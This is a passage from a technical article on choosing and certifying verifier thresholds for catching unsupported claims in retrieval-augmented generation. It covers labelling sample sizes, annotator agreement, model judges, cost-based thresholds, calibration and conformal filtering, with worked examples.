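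| 0.9 or more | 90,000 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 8,000 | 300 | 45 | 26.7 |
| Below 0.5 | 2,000 | 300 | 180 | 6.7 |

In the raw sample, 25.3 percent of claims are unsupported, but after weighting the estimate is 3.3 percent. One more error in the top row would raise that estimate by 0.3 percentage points, as much as 45 more errors in the bottom row would. With a claim threshold of 0.9, the residual error depends only on the top row. Low-scoring claims show what kinds of mistake the system makes, but a developer who wants to prove that accepted claims are safe has to label many high-scoring ones.

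### How many labels to collect

Suppose annotators check n accepted claims and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If a share e of accepted claims is unsupported, the chance that n independent claims are all supported is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The table gives the number of claims needed to show that the error rate is below a limit, given the number of errors found.

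| Limit on the error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The developer has to fix the sample size in advance. Adding claims until the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

These sample sizes are minimums, and a good system can still fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, a sample of 299 claims will be free of errors only 22 percent of the time. A sample of 628 with up to two errors allowed raises the chance of passing to about 39 percent. A team that expects its error rate to be only slightly below the limit should plan to label several times the minimum number of claims.

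### Claims from the same answer

The calculation assumes independent claims, but claims from one answer share a question, a search result and often a cause of failure. If each answer has m claims and the correlation between errors within an answer is ρ, then n claims are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example of clustered errors, ρ is about 0.10. With 20 claims per answer, the divisor is almost 3, so a developer would have to label nearly 900 claims to match 299 independent ones. The formula is only approximate when errors are this rare. Labelling one random claim from each of 299 answers is simpler, but it gives claims from short answers extra weight. Labelling several claims per answer yields less information per claim but is quicker, because the annotator has already read the passages.

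Confidence intervals have to account for the same grouping. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, used a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times with replacement and records how much the result varies. They redrew whole questions, keeping the three models' answers to each one together. Cochran tested differences between the two systems as if claims were independent, and acknowledged that this overstates the precision.

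All claims from an answer should also stay on the same side of any split between data for choosing a threshold and data for testing it. Otherwise the test contains near-copies of cases that influenced the choice. Splitting by question or source document is safer still. Chen and colleagues divided their training data this way, so that no reference text appeared on both sides.

### How far people agree

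Raw agreement can mislead when most claims are supported, because two annotators who accepted nearly everything would agree by chance. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) also measured agreement on news summaries with disputed labels.

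| Study | What people judged | People per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Sentences of RAG answers | 2 to 6 | κ = 0.46 (items with three votes) |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Disputed summaries | 2 | 83% and 88% on two datasets |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Truth of short answers | 2, on 300 answers | 90%, κ = 0.81 |
| Cochran | Claims with their cited passages | 2 | 94%, κ = 0.81 |

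The lowest agreement figure comes from TRIVIA+, the task most like a real RAG audit. Its contexts average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000, whereas Cochran's annotators saw only the passages each claim cited. Annotators may therefore agree more often when they check one claim against passages that someone has already located, but they still have to search the whole context before labelling a claim "not mentioned".

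Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds. After training, individual annotators were about 77 percent accurate, rising to 89 percent when two agreed. In the first stage of labelling, two annotators voted on each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The team then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and removed the least reliable. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each item in the rest of the data, which made up about two thirds of the total.

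When two annotators agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right at least 92 percent of the time. The gap suggests that people tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes help less than they would if errors were independent.

Label errors also weaken the bounds on the error rate. If annotators overlook half of all unsupported claims, 299 apparently clean claims show only that the error rate is below 2 percent. If they wrongly flag 1 percent of supported claims, they will flag about 30 in a sample of 2,995 even if every claim is supported. A second person therefore has to check every claim flagged as an error and a random share of those that passed.

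### Using models to find faulty labels

Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check expert-labelled summaries from two established datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two people then reviewed the cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. The reported figures imply that the reviewers overturned the original label in 22 of 41 QAGS-C cases and 78 of 100 SummEval cases. When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models 71 percent of the time on QAGS-C and 87 percent on SummEval.

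This is good evidence that models can find faulty labels, but weaker evidence that they judge better than people. The reviewers, two of the paper's authors, saw each model's reasons before deciding and had no special training for the task. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models. Nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed with the original label, so errors common to all three remained. A developer can use the method and avoid most of these problems by having reviewers record a verdict before they see the model's.

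### Labels of faithfulness and labels of truth

Many public datasets label answers as "hallucinated" without making clear whether this means unsupported or false. Valjakka and colleagues measured the difference on 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator found no factual error in 499 of them. Model judges labelled the same answers under two prompts. One prompt counted anything absent from a short reference answer as a hallucination, and the other counted only contradictions and false details.

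Under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 correct answers and missed 4 of the 401 incorrect ones. Under the second, it rejected 76 correct answers and missed 47 incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong rejections changed much less, from 84 to 54, so two strong models can produce very different results from the same prompt.

The gap would probably be narrower in RAG, because retrieved passages contain far more detail than a reference answer of a few words. RAG also carries the opposite risk, that a threshold chosen using truth labels could let through claims the documents don't support. Before using a public dataset for faithfulness, a developer should relabel a sample of its true but unsupported claims.

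### When a model may label in place of people

A model's accuracy against majority labels is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rarely practical with long documents.

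Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each and computes the agreement, R_human. It then replaces one label per item with the model's and computes the agreement again, R_mixed. After many repetitions, the model passes if this condition holds in at least 95 percent of them:

R_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − R_human) > R_human

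If human agreement is 0.46, for instance, the mixed agreement has to stay above 0.406. About 100 items are often enough.

In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35 percent), or 95 (47 percent) with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but on some of the other four, no model passed. A pass on one task therefore doesn't justify using the model on another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even random labels can pass.

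A pass means that the model is about as good as a typical annotator from the group, so the meaning of a pass depends on how good that group is. A pass is also weak evidence that the model catches rare errors. If 2 percent of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, and a model could miss both and still pass. People should continue to label the severe claims.

A model should also not label the data used to test a similar verifier. Chen and colleagues found that a model's labels for TRIVIA+ were 74.9 percent accurate. A verifier built on the same prompt had an F1 of 0.929 against those labels but 0.692 against human labels. The verifier and the labelling model made many of the same mistakes, which the test counted as correct verdicts.

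### Correcting a model's labels with a small human sample

A model that isn't good enough to replace people can still help to estimate an average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of good items it accepts) and specificity q₀ (the share of bad items it rejects). If the judge accepts a share p of all claims, the corrected share of supported claims is:

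(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 86.5 percent of claims, the corrected estimate is that 95 percent are supported. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that guesses, and a small value makes the estimate unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for every model the judge scores. In a biology test where the judge was little better than guessing on one model's answers, several corrected estimates ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

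Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average directly. The judge labels a large set of N claims, and people label a small set of n claims that the judge has also labelled:

estimate = (judge's average on N) + (average of human label − judge label on n)

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) applied this to RAG in *ARES*. They trained small judges on synthetic examples and found that the method required at least 150 human labels. With 200, they estimated the share of faithful answers on two datasets at 47.8 and 83.5 percent, where the true shares were 45.8 and 85.9 percent. The judge was right only 62.5 percent of the time on the first dataset, so the correction can produce a good estimate of the overall share even when the judge is often wrong about individual answers. Labels from GPT-4 worked less well than human ones, and they note that law, medicine and finance may require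 expert annotators.

PPI is less useful when errors are rare. The table uses two made-up cases to compare the 95 percent margin of error from 300 human labels alone with the margin when those labels are combined with 10,000 from a judge.

| | 40% of claims unsupported | 5% of claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagrees with people on | 15% of claims | 7% of claims |
| Margin, human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±2.5 points |
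| Margin, PPI | ±4.5 points | ±3.0 points |

In the second case the judge is more accurate, but using it makes the estimate worse. PPI narrows the margin only if the judge's rate of disagreement with people is below about e(1 − e), where e is the share of unsupported claims. If 1 percent of claims are unsupported, the judge must disagree with people on fewer than one claim in a hundred. Cochran's corrected scorer disagreed with the two annotators on 31 and 35 of 100 claims. PPI can therefore make it cheaper to compare systems whose errors are common, but a developer still has to pay for hundreds or thousands of human labels to show that very few accepted claims are unsupported.

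## Choosing a threshold from labelled scores

A developer can use a set of labelled claims (the calibration set) to measure how each possible claim threshold would have performed. As a made-up example, suppose people have labelled 1,000 claims drawn at random from normal traffic, each from a different answer.

| Verifier score | Claims | Unsupported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 3 | 99.5% |
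| 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 100 | 27 | 73% |
| Below 0.50 | 100 | 60 | 40% |

The sample contains 900 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones. The next table shows results for a threshold at the lower edge of each of the top three bands. Residual error is the share of accepted claims that are unsupported.

| Claim threshold | Accepted | Misses | Residual error | 95% upper bound | Supported claims kept |
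|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 13 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 96% |

The upper bound allows for luck in the sample, and extends the 3/n rule to samples that contain errors. For k misses among n accepted claims, it is the error rate e at which k or fewer misses would occur only 5 percent of the time:

Σ (n choose i) eⁱ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

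If the limit on residual error is 2 percent, a threshold of 0.80 is too low, because the upper bound on the error is 2.6 percent, even though the estimate is 1.6 percent. The team has to either raise the threshold to 0.95, losing another fifth of its supported claims, or label more claims. At the same rate of misses, it would need about 4,000 accepted claims instead of 800 to bring the bound below 2 percent.

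Small samples can make this gap wide. In one experiment in *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), about 7.4 percent of accepted items were wrong, far below the target of 20 percent. But each trial had only about 40 accepted items, so the exact interval ran from 1.6 to 20.4 percent and the result did not certify the target.

The bounds also assume that the developer chose the threshold before seeing the labels. A developer who tries three thresholds and keeps the most convenient one has three chances of a lucky result. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labels and compute the bound on another. Splitting the 5 percent risk equally between the three thresholds also works, and raises the bound at 0.95 from 1.3 percent to just over 1.5 percent.

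### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a claim is supported, C_miss the cost of accepting an unsupported claim, and C_block the cost of rejecting a supported one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_miss, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_block. Accepting is cheaper when:

p > C_miss / (C_miss + C_block)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of this rule that also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to exceed 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a blocked claim, p has to exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, 0.99. Many classifiers use 0.5 by default, which is most likely not the best choice, according to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn.

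The rule applies to probabilities, not raw verifier scores. In the sample, the share of claims in each score band that are supported estimates p. At a cost ratio of 1, the top three bands qualify, so the score threshold is 0.50. At 9, only the top two qualify, and the threshold rises to 0.80. At 99, only the top band qualifies, and the threshold rises to 0.95. Adding up the costs, in units of the cost of blocking one supported claim, confirms these thresholds.

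| Cost of a miss | Total cost at 0.95 | Total cost at 0.80 | Total cost at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 126 | 80 |
| 9 | 330 | 230 | 400 |
| 99 | 600 | 1,400 | 4,000 |

The rule applies to the claims nearest the threshold, not to all accepted claims, because easy claims with higher scores raise the overall share that is supported. At a threshold of 0.50, 95.6 percent of all accepted claims are supported, which is above the required 90 percent. But only 73 percent of the claims scoring between 0.50 and 0.80 are supported, and accepting them causes more loss than it prevents.

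Few teams can say whether a miss is 30 or 60 times as bad as a blocked claim, but they seldom need to, because each threshold is best over a range of ratios. In the sample, 0.50 is the best of the three thresholds for ratios up to 2.7, 0.80 from 2.7 to 19, and 0.95 from 19 to 199. Above 199, rejecting every claim is better than accepting even the top band. The 199 limit is uncertain because it depends on three misses. If the true error rate in the top band were at its upper bound of 1.3 percent, the limit would be about 77, and rejecting every claim would be better at a ratio of 99.

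Elkan recommends measuring costs and benefits from a single baseline. A natural baseline is the user's position without the claim. Blocking a claim then leaves the user at the baseline, showing a supported claim brings a benefit, and showing an unsupported one does harm. If the system withholds the whole answer when it rejects one claim, C_block must also include the value of the other claims.

The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, so it should be surer that a payment is legitimate when the amount is large. A RAG system could likewise require a higher probability for a claim about a dose than for one about pack size.

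### When a person can check the claim

A person can review a doubtful claim instead of leaving the decision to the system. If a review costs C_review and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest choice is to:

- accept the claim if p > 1 − C_review / C_miss
- reject it if p < C_review / C_block
- send it to a reviewer otherwise

Suppose a miss costs 9 and a review costs 0.2, in units of one blocked claim. The system accepts claims with p above 0.978, rejects those below 0.2 and sends the rest for review. In the sample, it accepts the top band and sends the other 400 for review. The total cost is 27 for the three misses plus 80 for the reviews, or 107, compared with 230 without review. If a review costs 0.5, only the 100 claims in the third band are worth reviewing, and the total is 207. No claim is worth reviewing once a review costs more than C_miss × C_block / (C_miss + C_block), which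 is 0.9 here.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derives a similar pair of thresholds from a classifier's measured error rates and tests them on a diabetes dataset with 768 patients. Tortorella kept the penalty for referral fixed and tried seven combinations of the other penalties and rewards. Referral was worthwhile in only three. Across those three, doubling the penalty for errors widened the range of scores to refer from 0.20–0.25 to 0.10–0.70, and doubling it again widened the range to 0.10–0.90. With the widest range, the system referred more than half of the test patients, so an organisation that sets a very high penalty for errors needs enough reviewers to handle the referrals.

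Reviewers make mistakes too, and their expected mistakes add to the real cost of a review. The trained annotators for TRIVIA+ were individually right only about 77 percent of the time. The verifier's probabilities also have to be accurate. *Learning with Rejection* credits C. K. Chow with first studying the trade-off between errors and referrals. Chow's rule refers a case to a reviewer when no verdict is probable enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities make this rule suboptimal, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

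### Ranking and calibration

AUC measures how well a verifier ranks supported claims above unsupported ones, while calibration measures how closely its scores match the share of claims that are actually supported. A verifier can have either property without the other. One that gave all 1,000 sample claims a score of 0.90 would be perfectly calibrated on the sample, since 90 percent are supported, but no threshold could separate the supported claims from the unsupported ones. Halving every score from a well-calibrated verifier would make the scores too low but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

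Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by grouping scores into bands:

ECE = Σ (claims in band / all claims) × |share supported − average score|

Suppose the average scores in the four sample bands are 0.98, 0.88, 0.65 and 0.25. The shares of claims supported are 0.995, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.40, so the ECE is 0.046 and the verifier is underconfident in every band. At a cost ratio of 9, the required probability is 0.9. A developer who applied that threshold directly to the raw scores would reject a typical claim in the second band, scored 0.88, although 95 percent of the claims in that band are supported.

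*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) measured both properties for six detection methods on 600 answers from small models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.083, but its AUC of 0.527 was barely better than guessing. Self-consistency, which measures agreement between repeated answers, had worse calibration, with an ECE of 0.372, but a higher AUC of 0.638. An entailment model gave 74 percent of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not the answers were correct, so a small change to a threshold in that range could affect many answers.

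These results show that a method can have one of the two properties without the other, but they are weak evidence about which method to use. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and Cherif judged answers by their truth instead of their faithfulness to retrieved text. The raw scores for semantic entropy also ran in the wrong direction, and Cherif reversed them before computing these figures.

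If a verifier ranks claims well but its probabilities are wrong, Elkan suggests finding the threshold empirically, as in the 1,000-claim table. A developer who wants to use the cost rule directly, or change the costs later without repeating the search, needs to correct the probabilities.

### Correcting the scores

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled scores:

P(supported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

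Here s is the verifier score, and fitting sets a and b to match the labels as closely as possible. The method works with fairly few labels because it estimates only two numbers, but the true relationship may not have this shape. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. If a lower band has a higher share of supported claims than the one above it, the method merges the two. It can follow almost any rising pattern, but it needs more labels because each step depends on the claims near it.

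For the four bands in the sample, isotonic regression returns 0.40, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.995, the same as the observed shares, because these already rise from band to band. Platt scaling, with every claim set to its band's average score, gives about 0.34, 0.86, 0.96 and 0.979. This lowers the ECE from 0.046 to about 0.031, but the top band's estimate is now below the 0.99 required at a cost ratio of 99. A developer with that ratio would reject every claim. Fitting the same curve to the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), raises the top estimate to 0.993. Before using a strict threshold, a developer should check the top band separately, because the ECE is an average and can be low even when that band's estimate is wrong.

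Neither method can improve a poor ranking. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores as long as b is positive, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. Both need labels that the developer doesn't reuse for testing. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) fits a logistic curve to human labels of groundedness, then uses a second labelled sample to measure the remaining uncertainty.

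In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the share of an answer's claims that passed checking predicted correctness with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, lower than the 0.139 for the model's stated confidence. Platt scaling on a held-out half of the data reduced the claim share's ECE to 0.060. But in an audit of 205 of the verifier's flags, 203 concerned details with no bearing on the answer, a problem that better calibration cannot fix.

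In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) compared perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the words of an answer, with a score combining perplexity with three other measures. On answers with deliberately inserted errors, the combined score had an ECE of 0.035, against 0.072 for Platt-scaled perplexity. They then set thresholds so that at least 95 percent of flagged answers were unsupported. The combined score caught a median of 30 percent of unsupported answers and perplexity caught 37 percent, so the better-calibrated score was slightly less useful for flagging them.

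### Thresholds from ROC curves and target rates

A developer who doesn't want to say how serious each kind of error is can choose a threshold from the error rates alone. An ROC curve has one point for each threshold, with the share of unsupported claims that the system accepts on the horizontal axis and the share of supported claims that it accepts on the vertical axis. The sample gives (0.03, 0.66) at a threshold of 0.95, (0.13, 0.87) at 0.80 and (0.40, 0.96) at 0.50. The area under the curve (AUC) is about 0.92. The table shows the thresholds that several common rules give.

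| Rule | Threshold | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 for accepting supported claims | 0.50 | 4.4% |
| Largest gap between the two rates (Youden's J) | 0.80 | 1.6% |
| Keep at least 80% of supported claims | 0.80 | 1.6% |
| Keep at least 95% of supported claims | 0.50 | 4.4% |
| Keep at least 99% of supported claims | None: accept everything | 10% |
| Catch at least 95% of unsupported claims | 0.95 | 0.5% |

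These rules contain hidden assumptions about costs. Youden's J gives the same threshold as the cost rule with a ratio of 9 because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 9 to 1 in this sample. With different proportions, it would correspond to a different ratio.

Raising the two kinds of target also moves the threshold in opposite directions. Raising the share of supported claims to keep from 80 to 99 percent removes the threshold altogether, whereas raising the share of unsupported claims to catch makes it stricter. Sinha's 95 percent target was of the second kind. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) uses the first kind, setting the threshold to accept 90 percent of supported statements. It also reports how many contradicted statements each verifier accepts at that threshold, which a developer needs to know as well. Three verifiers in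 that study accepted more than 95 percent of supported statements when the target was 90, presumably because many statements had tied scores.

### The BlackRock study

The most direct study of how to choose a faithfulness threshold is *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the asset manager BlackRock. It recommends starting with the risks of the application and the stakeholders' tolerance for each kind of error. A team setting a threshold then expresses that tolerance as a confidence level, collects labelled data, and chooses and cross-validates the threshold. The paper leaves open how to measure the tolerance.

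They tested the procedure on HaluBench, a public dataset of about 15,000 questions, contexts and answers with human labels. Removing answers of fewer than three tokens left 9,616 examples, and removing those that Ragas or UpTrain could not score left 7,703. Three open-source libraries then scored each answer, all using GPT-4o mini. Ragas counts the claims that the context supports. DeepEval focuses on contradictions. UpTrain gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for right, ambiguous or wrong, and averages the scores. The thresholds therefore apply to the faithfulness score of a whole answer, not to individual claims.

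Sarmah and colleagues tried several methods at five confidence levels. The simplest sets limits at the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and these limits fell below 0 and above 1 for every library. The next, empirical recall, finds the threshold that a given share of non-hallucinated answers pass.

| Recall target | UpTrain | DeepEval | Ragas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
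| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that each library needs its own threshold. All three used the same answers and the same model, but if the aim is to pass 80 percent of good answers, a threshold of 0.67 would be too lax for one library and too strict for another. The method used to set the threshold made an even larger difference. For Ragas at the 80 percent level, estimating the distribution of scores for good and bad answers gave a threshold of 0.13 instead of 0.67.

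The lower rows are dangerous if a reader takes "95% confidence" to mean a strict check. Recall here is the share of good answers that pass, so a higher target loosens the threshold. The paper's explanation makes this misreading more likely, because its example of a 95 percent level is accepting only 5 percent hallucination. It also calls the fall to zero "overly conservative behavior", although a threshold of zero passes every answer, including the hallucinated ones. For the ROC method, the paper defines 95 percent as letting through 5 percent of hallucinated answers, so a higher level does make the check stricter. A legal or medical team that followed the recall table would weaken its check each time it chose a higher confidence level.

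Sarmah and colleagues recognise that a threshold of zero is uninformative. They found conformal prediction, which sets thresholds with a statistical guarantee, more useful at high levels. Their results contain at least one apparent error. One method has a recall of 100 percent at a Ragas threshold of about 0.50, whereas another has a recall of 93.6 percent at almost the same threshold.

There seems to be no direct replication, but later studies have tested parts of the result. In the BlackRock data, DeepEval gave many hallucinated answers a perfect score, and *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests why. In that study, DeepEval's average faithfulness score was 0.89 to 0.90 for answers written from retrieved passages and 0.978 for answers written with no context. A claim cannot contradict an empty context, and an invented claim can also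 pass when nothing in the retrieved context contradicts it.

Ragas had the opposite problem in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small test on questions that the supplied text only partly covered. Ragas scored all 20 hand-labelled responses below 1, including the five with no unsupported claims, and no threshold separated those five from the other 15. It had counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Changing the threshold cannot correct a scorer whose definition of support differs from the annotators'.

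*RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a lightweight detector, based mainly on word overlap, on all 14,900 HaluBench examples. With the data split at random, its AUC was 0.879. HaluBench combines six sources, and when the detector was trained on five and tested on the sixth, the average AUC fell to 0.466, worse than guessing. Training on 50 labelled examples from the new source raised it to 0.665, and 200 examples raised it to 0.685. This detector is very different from the three libraries, but the result casts doubt on the BlackRock cross-validation, which balanced the labels in each part without holding out any source. Thresholds that are stable in such a test may not work on a company's own documents.

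Bouchard and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing thresholds. They chose thresholds that maximised F1 on claims from one dataset and applied them to another. The loss in F1 was at most 0.028 when the scoring method stayed the same and up to 0.088 when it changed. However, many of the F1 values on the second dataset are exactly 0.844, which probably means that the best threshold accepted nearly every claim, and a threshold that filters out so little transfers easily.

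Labelled data can also show that no threshold is good enough, in which case the remedy is a better verifier. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a model on 120 claims of a kind it had not been trained to check, half of them unsupported. The model accepted one in three unsupported claims, and no threshold brought its error rate down to the target of 10 percent. At a threshold of 0.65, it decided only 17.5 percent of the claims and got 23.8 percent of those wrong.

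### How the base rate changes residual error

Even if a verifier performs identically on two kinds of question, its residual error depends on how many claims were unsupported to begin with. Let e be that share (the base rate), c the share of unsupported claims that the verifier catches and k the share of supported claims that it accepts:

residual error = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)k]

Suppose a verifier catches 80 percent of unsupported claims and accepts 95 percent of supported ones. If 10 percent of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it accepts 20 unsupported claims and 855 supported ones, so the residual error is 2.3 percent. If 2 percent are unsupported, it accepts 4 unsupported claims and 931 supported ones, and the residual error falls to 0.4 percent. The table applies the formula to the thresholds from the 1,000-claim sample.

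| Claim threshold | 2% unsupported | 10% unsupported | 30% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 15.2% |

A threshold of 0.50 on questions the system handles well leaves fewer errors than a threshold of 0.95 on questions it handles badly. Improving the search or the answering model can therefore reduce the remaining errors more than raising the threshold would, without rejecting more supported claims.

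Elkan also shows how to update a calibrated probability when the base rate changes. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds of support = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

In the sample, a claim scored between 0.80 and 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 of being supported, and the overall odds are 9 to 1. If 30 percent of claims were unsupported, the overall odds would be 7 to 3, and the claim's odds would fall to about 4.9 to 1, a probability of 0.83. The claim would no longer meet the 0.9 requirement for a cost ratio of 9. If only 2 percent were unsupported, the probability would rise to 0.990, just enough for a cost ratio of 99.

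Base rates vary widely in real data. On the three tasks in RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues accepted the half of answers that their RAGScope detector scored as least risky.

| Task | Unfaithful before filtering | Unfaithful among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Summarisation | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Turning data into text | 64.3% | 53.6% |

The detector was also less accurate on the last two tasks, so the base rate doesn't explain the whole difference. But on the last task, even a perfect detector would have left 28.6 percent of accepted answers unfaithful, because fewer than half of the answers were faithful. A rule that accepts a fixed share of answers does so even when more of them are unfaithful, whereas a fixed threshold would at least accept fewer answers.

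In Cherif's study, error rates ranged from 2.5 percent on school science questions to 93 percent on questions designed to trigger misconceptions. Thresholds tuned on the misconception questions scored an F1 of 0.85 on those questions and 0.06 on the science questions. Even the 0.85 is unimpressive, since flagging every answer to the misconception questions would have scored 0.96.

The odds formula assumes that only the proportion of unsupported claims changes, not how the verifier scores them. A change in retrieval can break that assumption. When Ansari and Agrahari supplied only the top retrieved passage, the AUC of perplexity fell to 0.285 for one combination of model and dataset and 0.200 for another, so unsupported answers tended to score as safer than supported ones. The models were filling gaps in the passage from memory, using words to which they assigned high probability. With two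 passages, both AUCs recovered to about 0.75. Adjusting for the base rate could not have corrected the reversed scores, so a team that changes how many passages its system retrieves needs new labels before reusing its old threshold.

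## Removing weak claims with a statistical guarantee

A limit on residual error applies to individual claims, but users read whole answers. Conformal filtering deletes claims that score below a threshold, which is set so that a target share of answers, such as 95 percent, contains no unsupported claims. It adapts conformal prediction, a general method for turning any score into a decision with a known error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the technique for answers that a model generates without retrieval. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) applied it to RAG under the name Conformal-RAG.

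### Setting the threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n answers from the system as a calibration set. Split them into claims, score every claim and label it as supported or unsupported.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut above which every claim is supported. This is the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or zero if it has none.
3. Sort the n cuts from lowest to highest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the share of answers that may fail, and the brackets mean rounding up.
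4. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold.

In the leaflet answer from the start, the invented four-hour interval scored 0.55, which is therefore that answer's cut. Suppose a calibration set of nine answers has the cuts 0, 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.91. For an 80 percent target, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest cut, 0.62. For a 90 percent target, k = 9 and the threshold is 0.91. The table shows both thresholds applied to a new answer with made-up scores.

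| Claim in the new answer | In the leaflet? | Verifier score | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two tablets at a time | Yes | 0.97 | keep | keep |
| With food | Yes | 0.93 | keep | keep |
| At most six tablets in 24 hours | Yes | 0.88 | keep | delete |
| Ask a doctor first if you have kidney disease | Yes | 0.70 | keep | delete |
| At least four hours between doses | No | 0.58 | delete | delete |

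Both thresholds remove the invented interval. The stricter one also removes the daily limit and the kidney warning, because one calibration answer contained an unsupported claim that scored 0.91.

The new answer has a cut too, but finding it would require labelling its claims. The method assumes the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning any of the ten could equally well have been the new one. The new answer's cut is therefore equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth smallest of the other nine, in which case every claim above the threshold is supported.

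This guarantee does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how accurate the verifier is. A poor verifier gives some unsupported claims high scores, which raises the threshold. The system then deletes more supported claims, but the share of answers with errors stays within the limit.

### How many calibration answers a target needs

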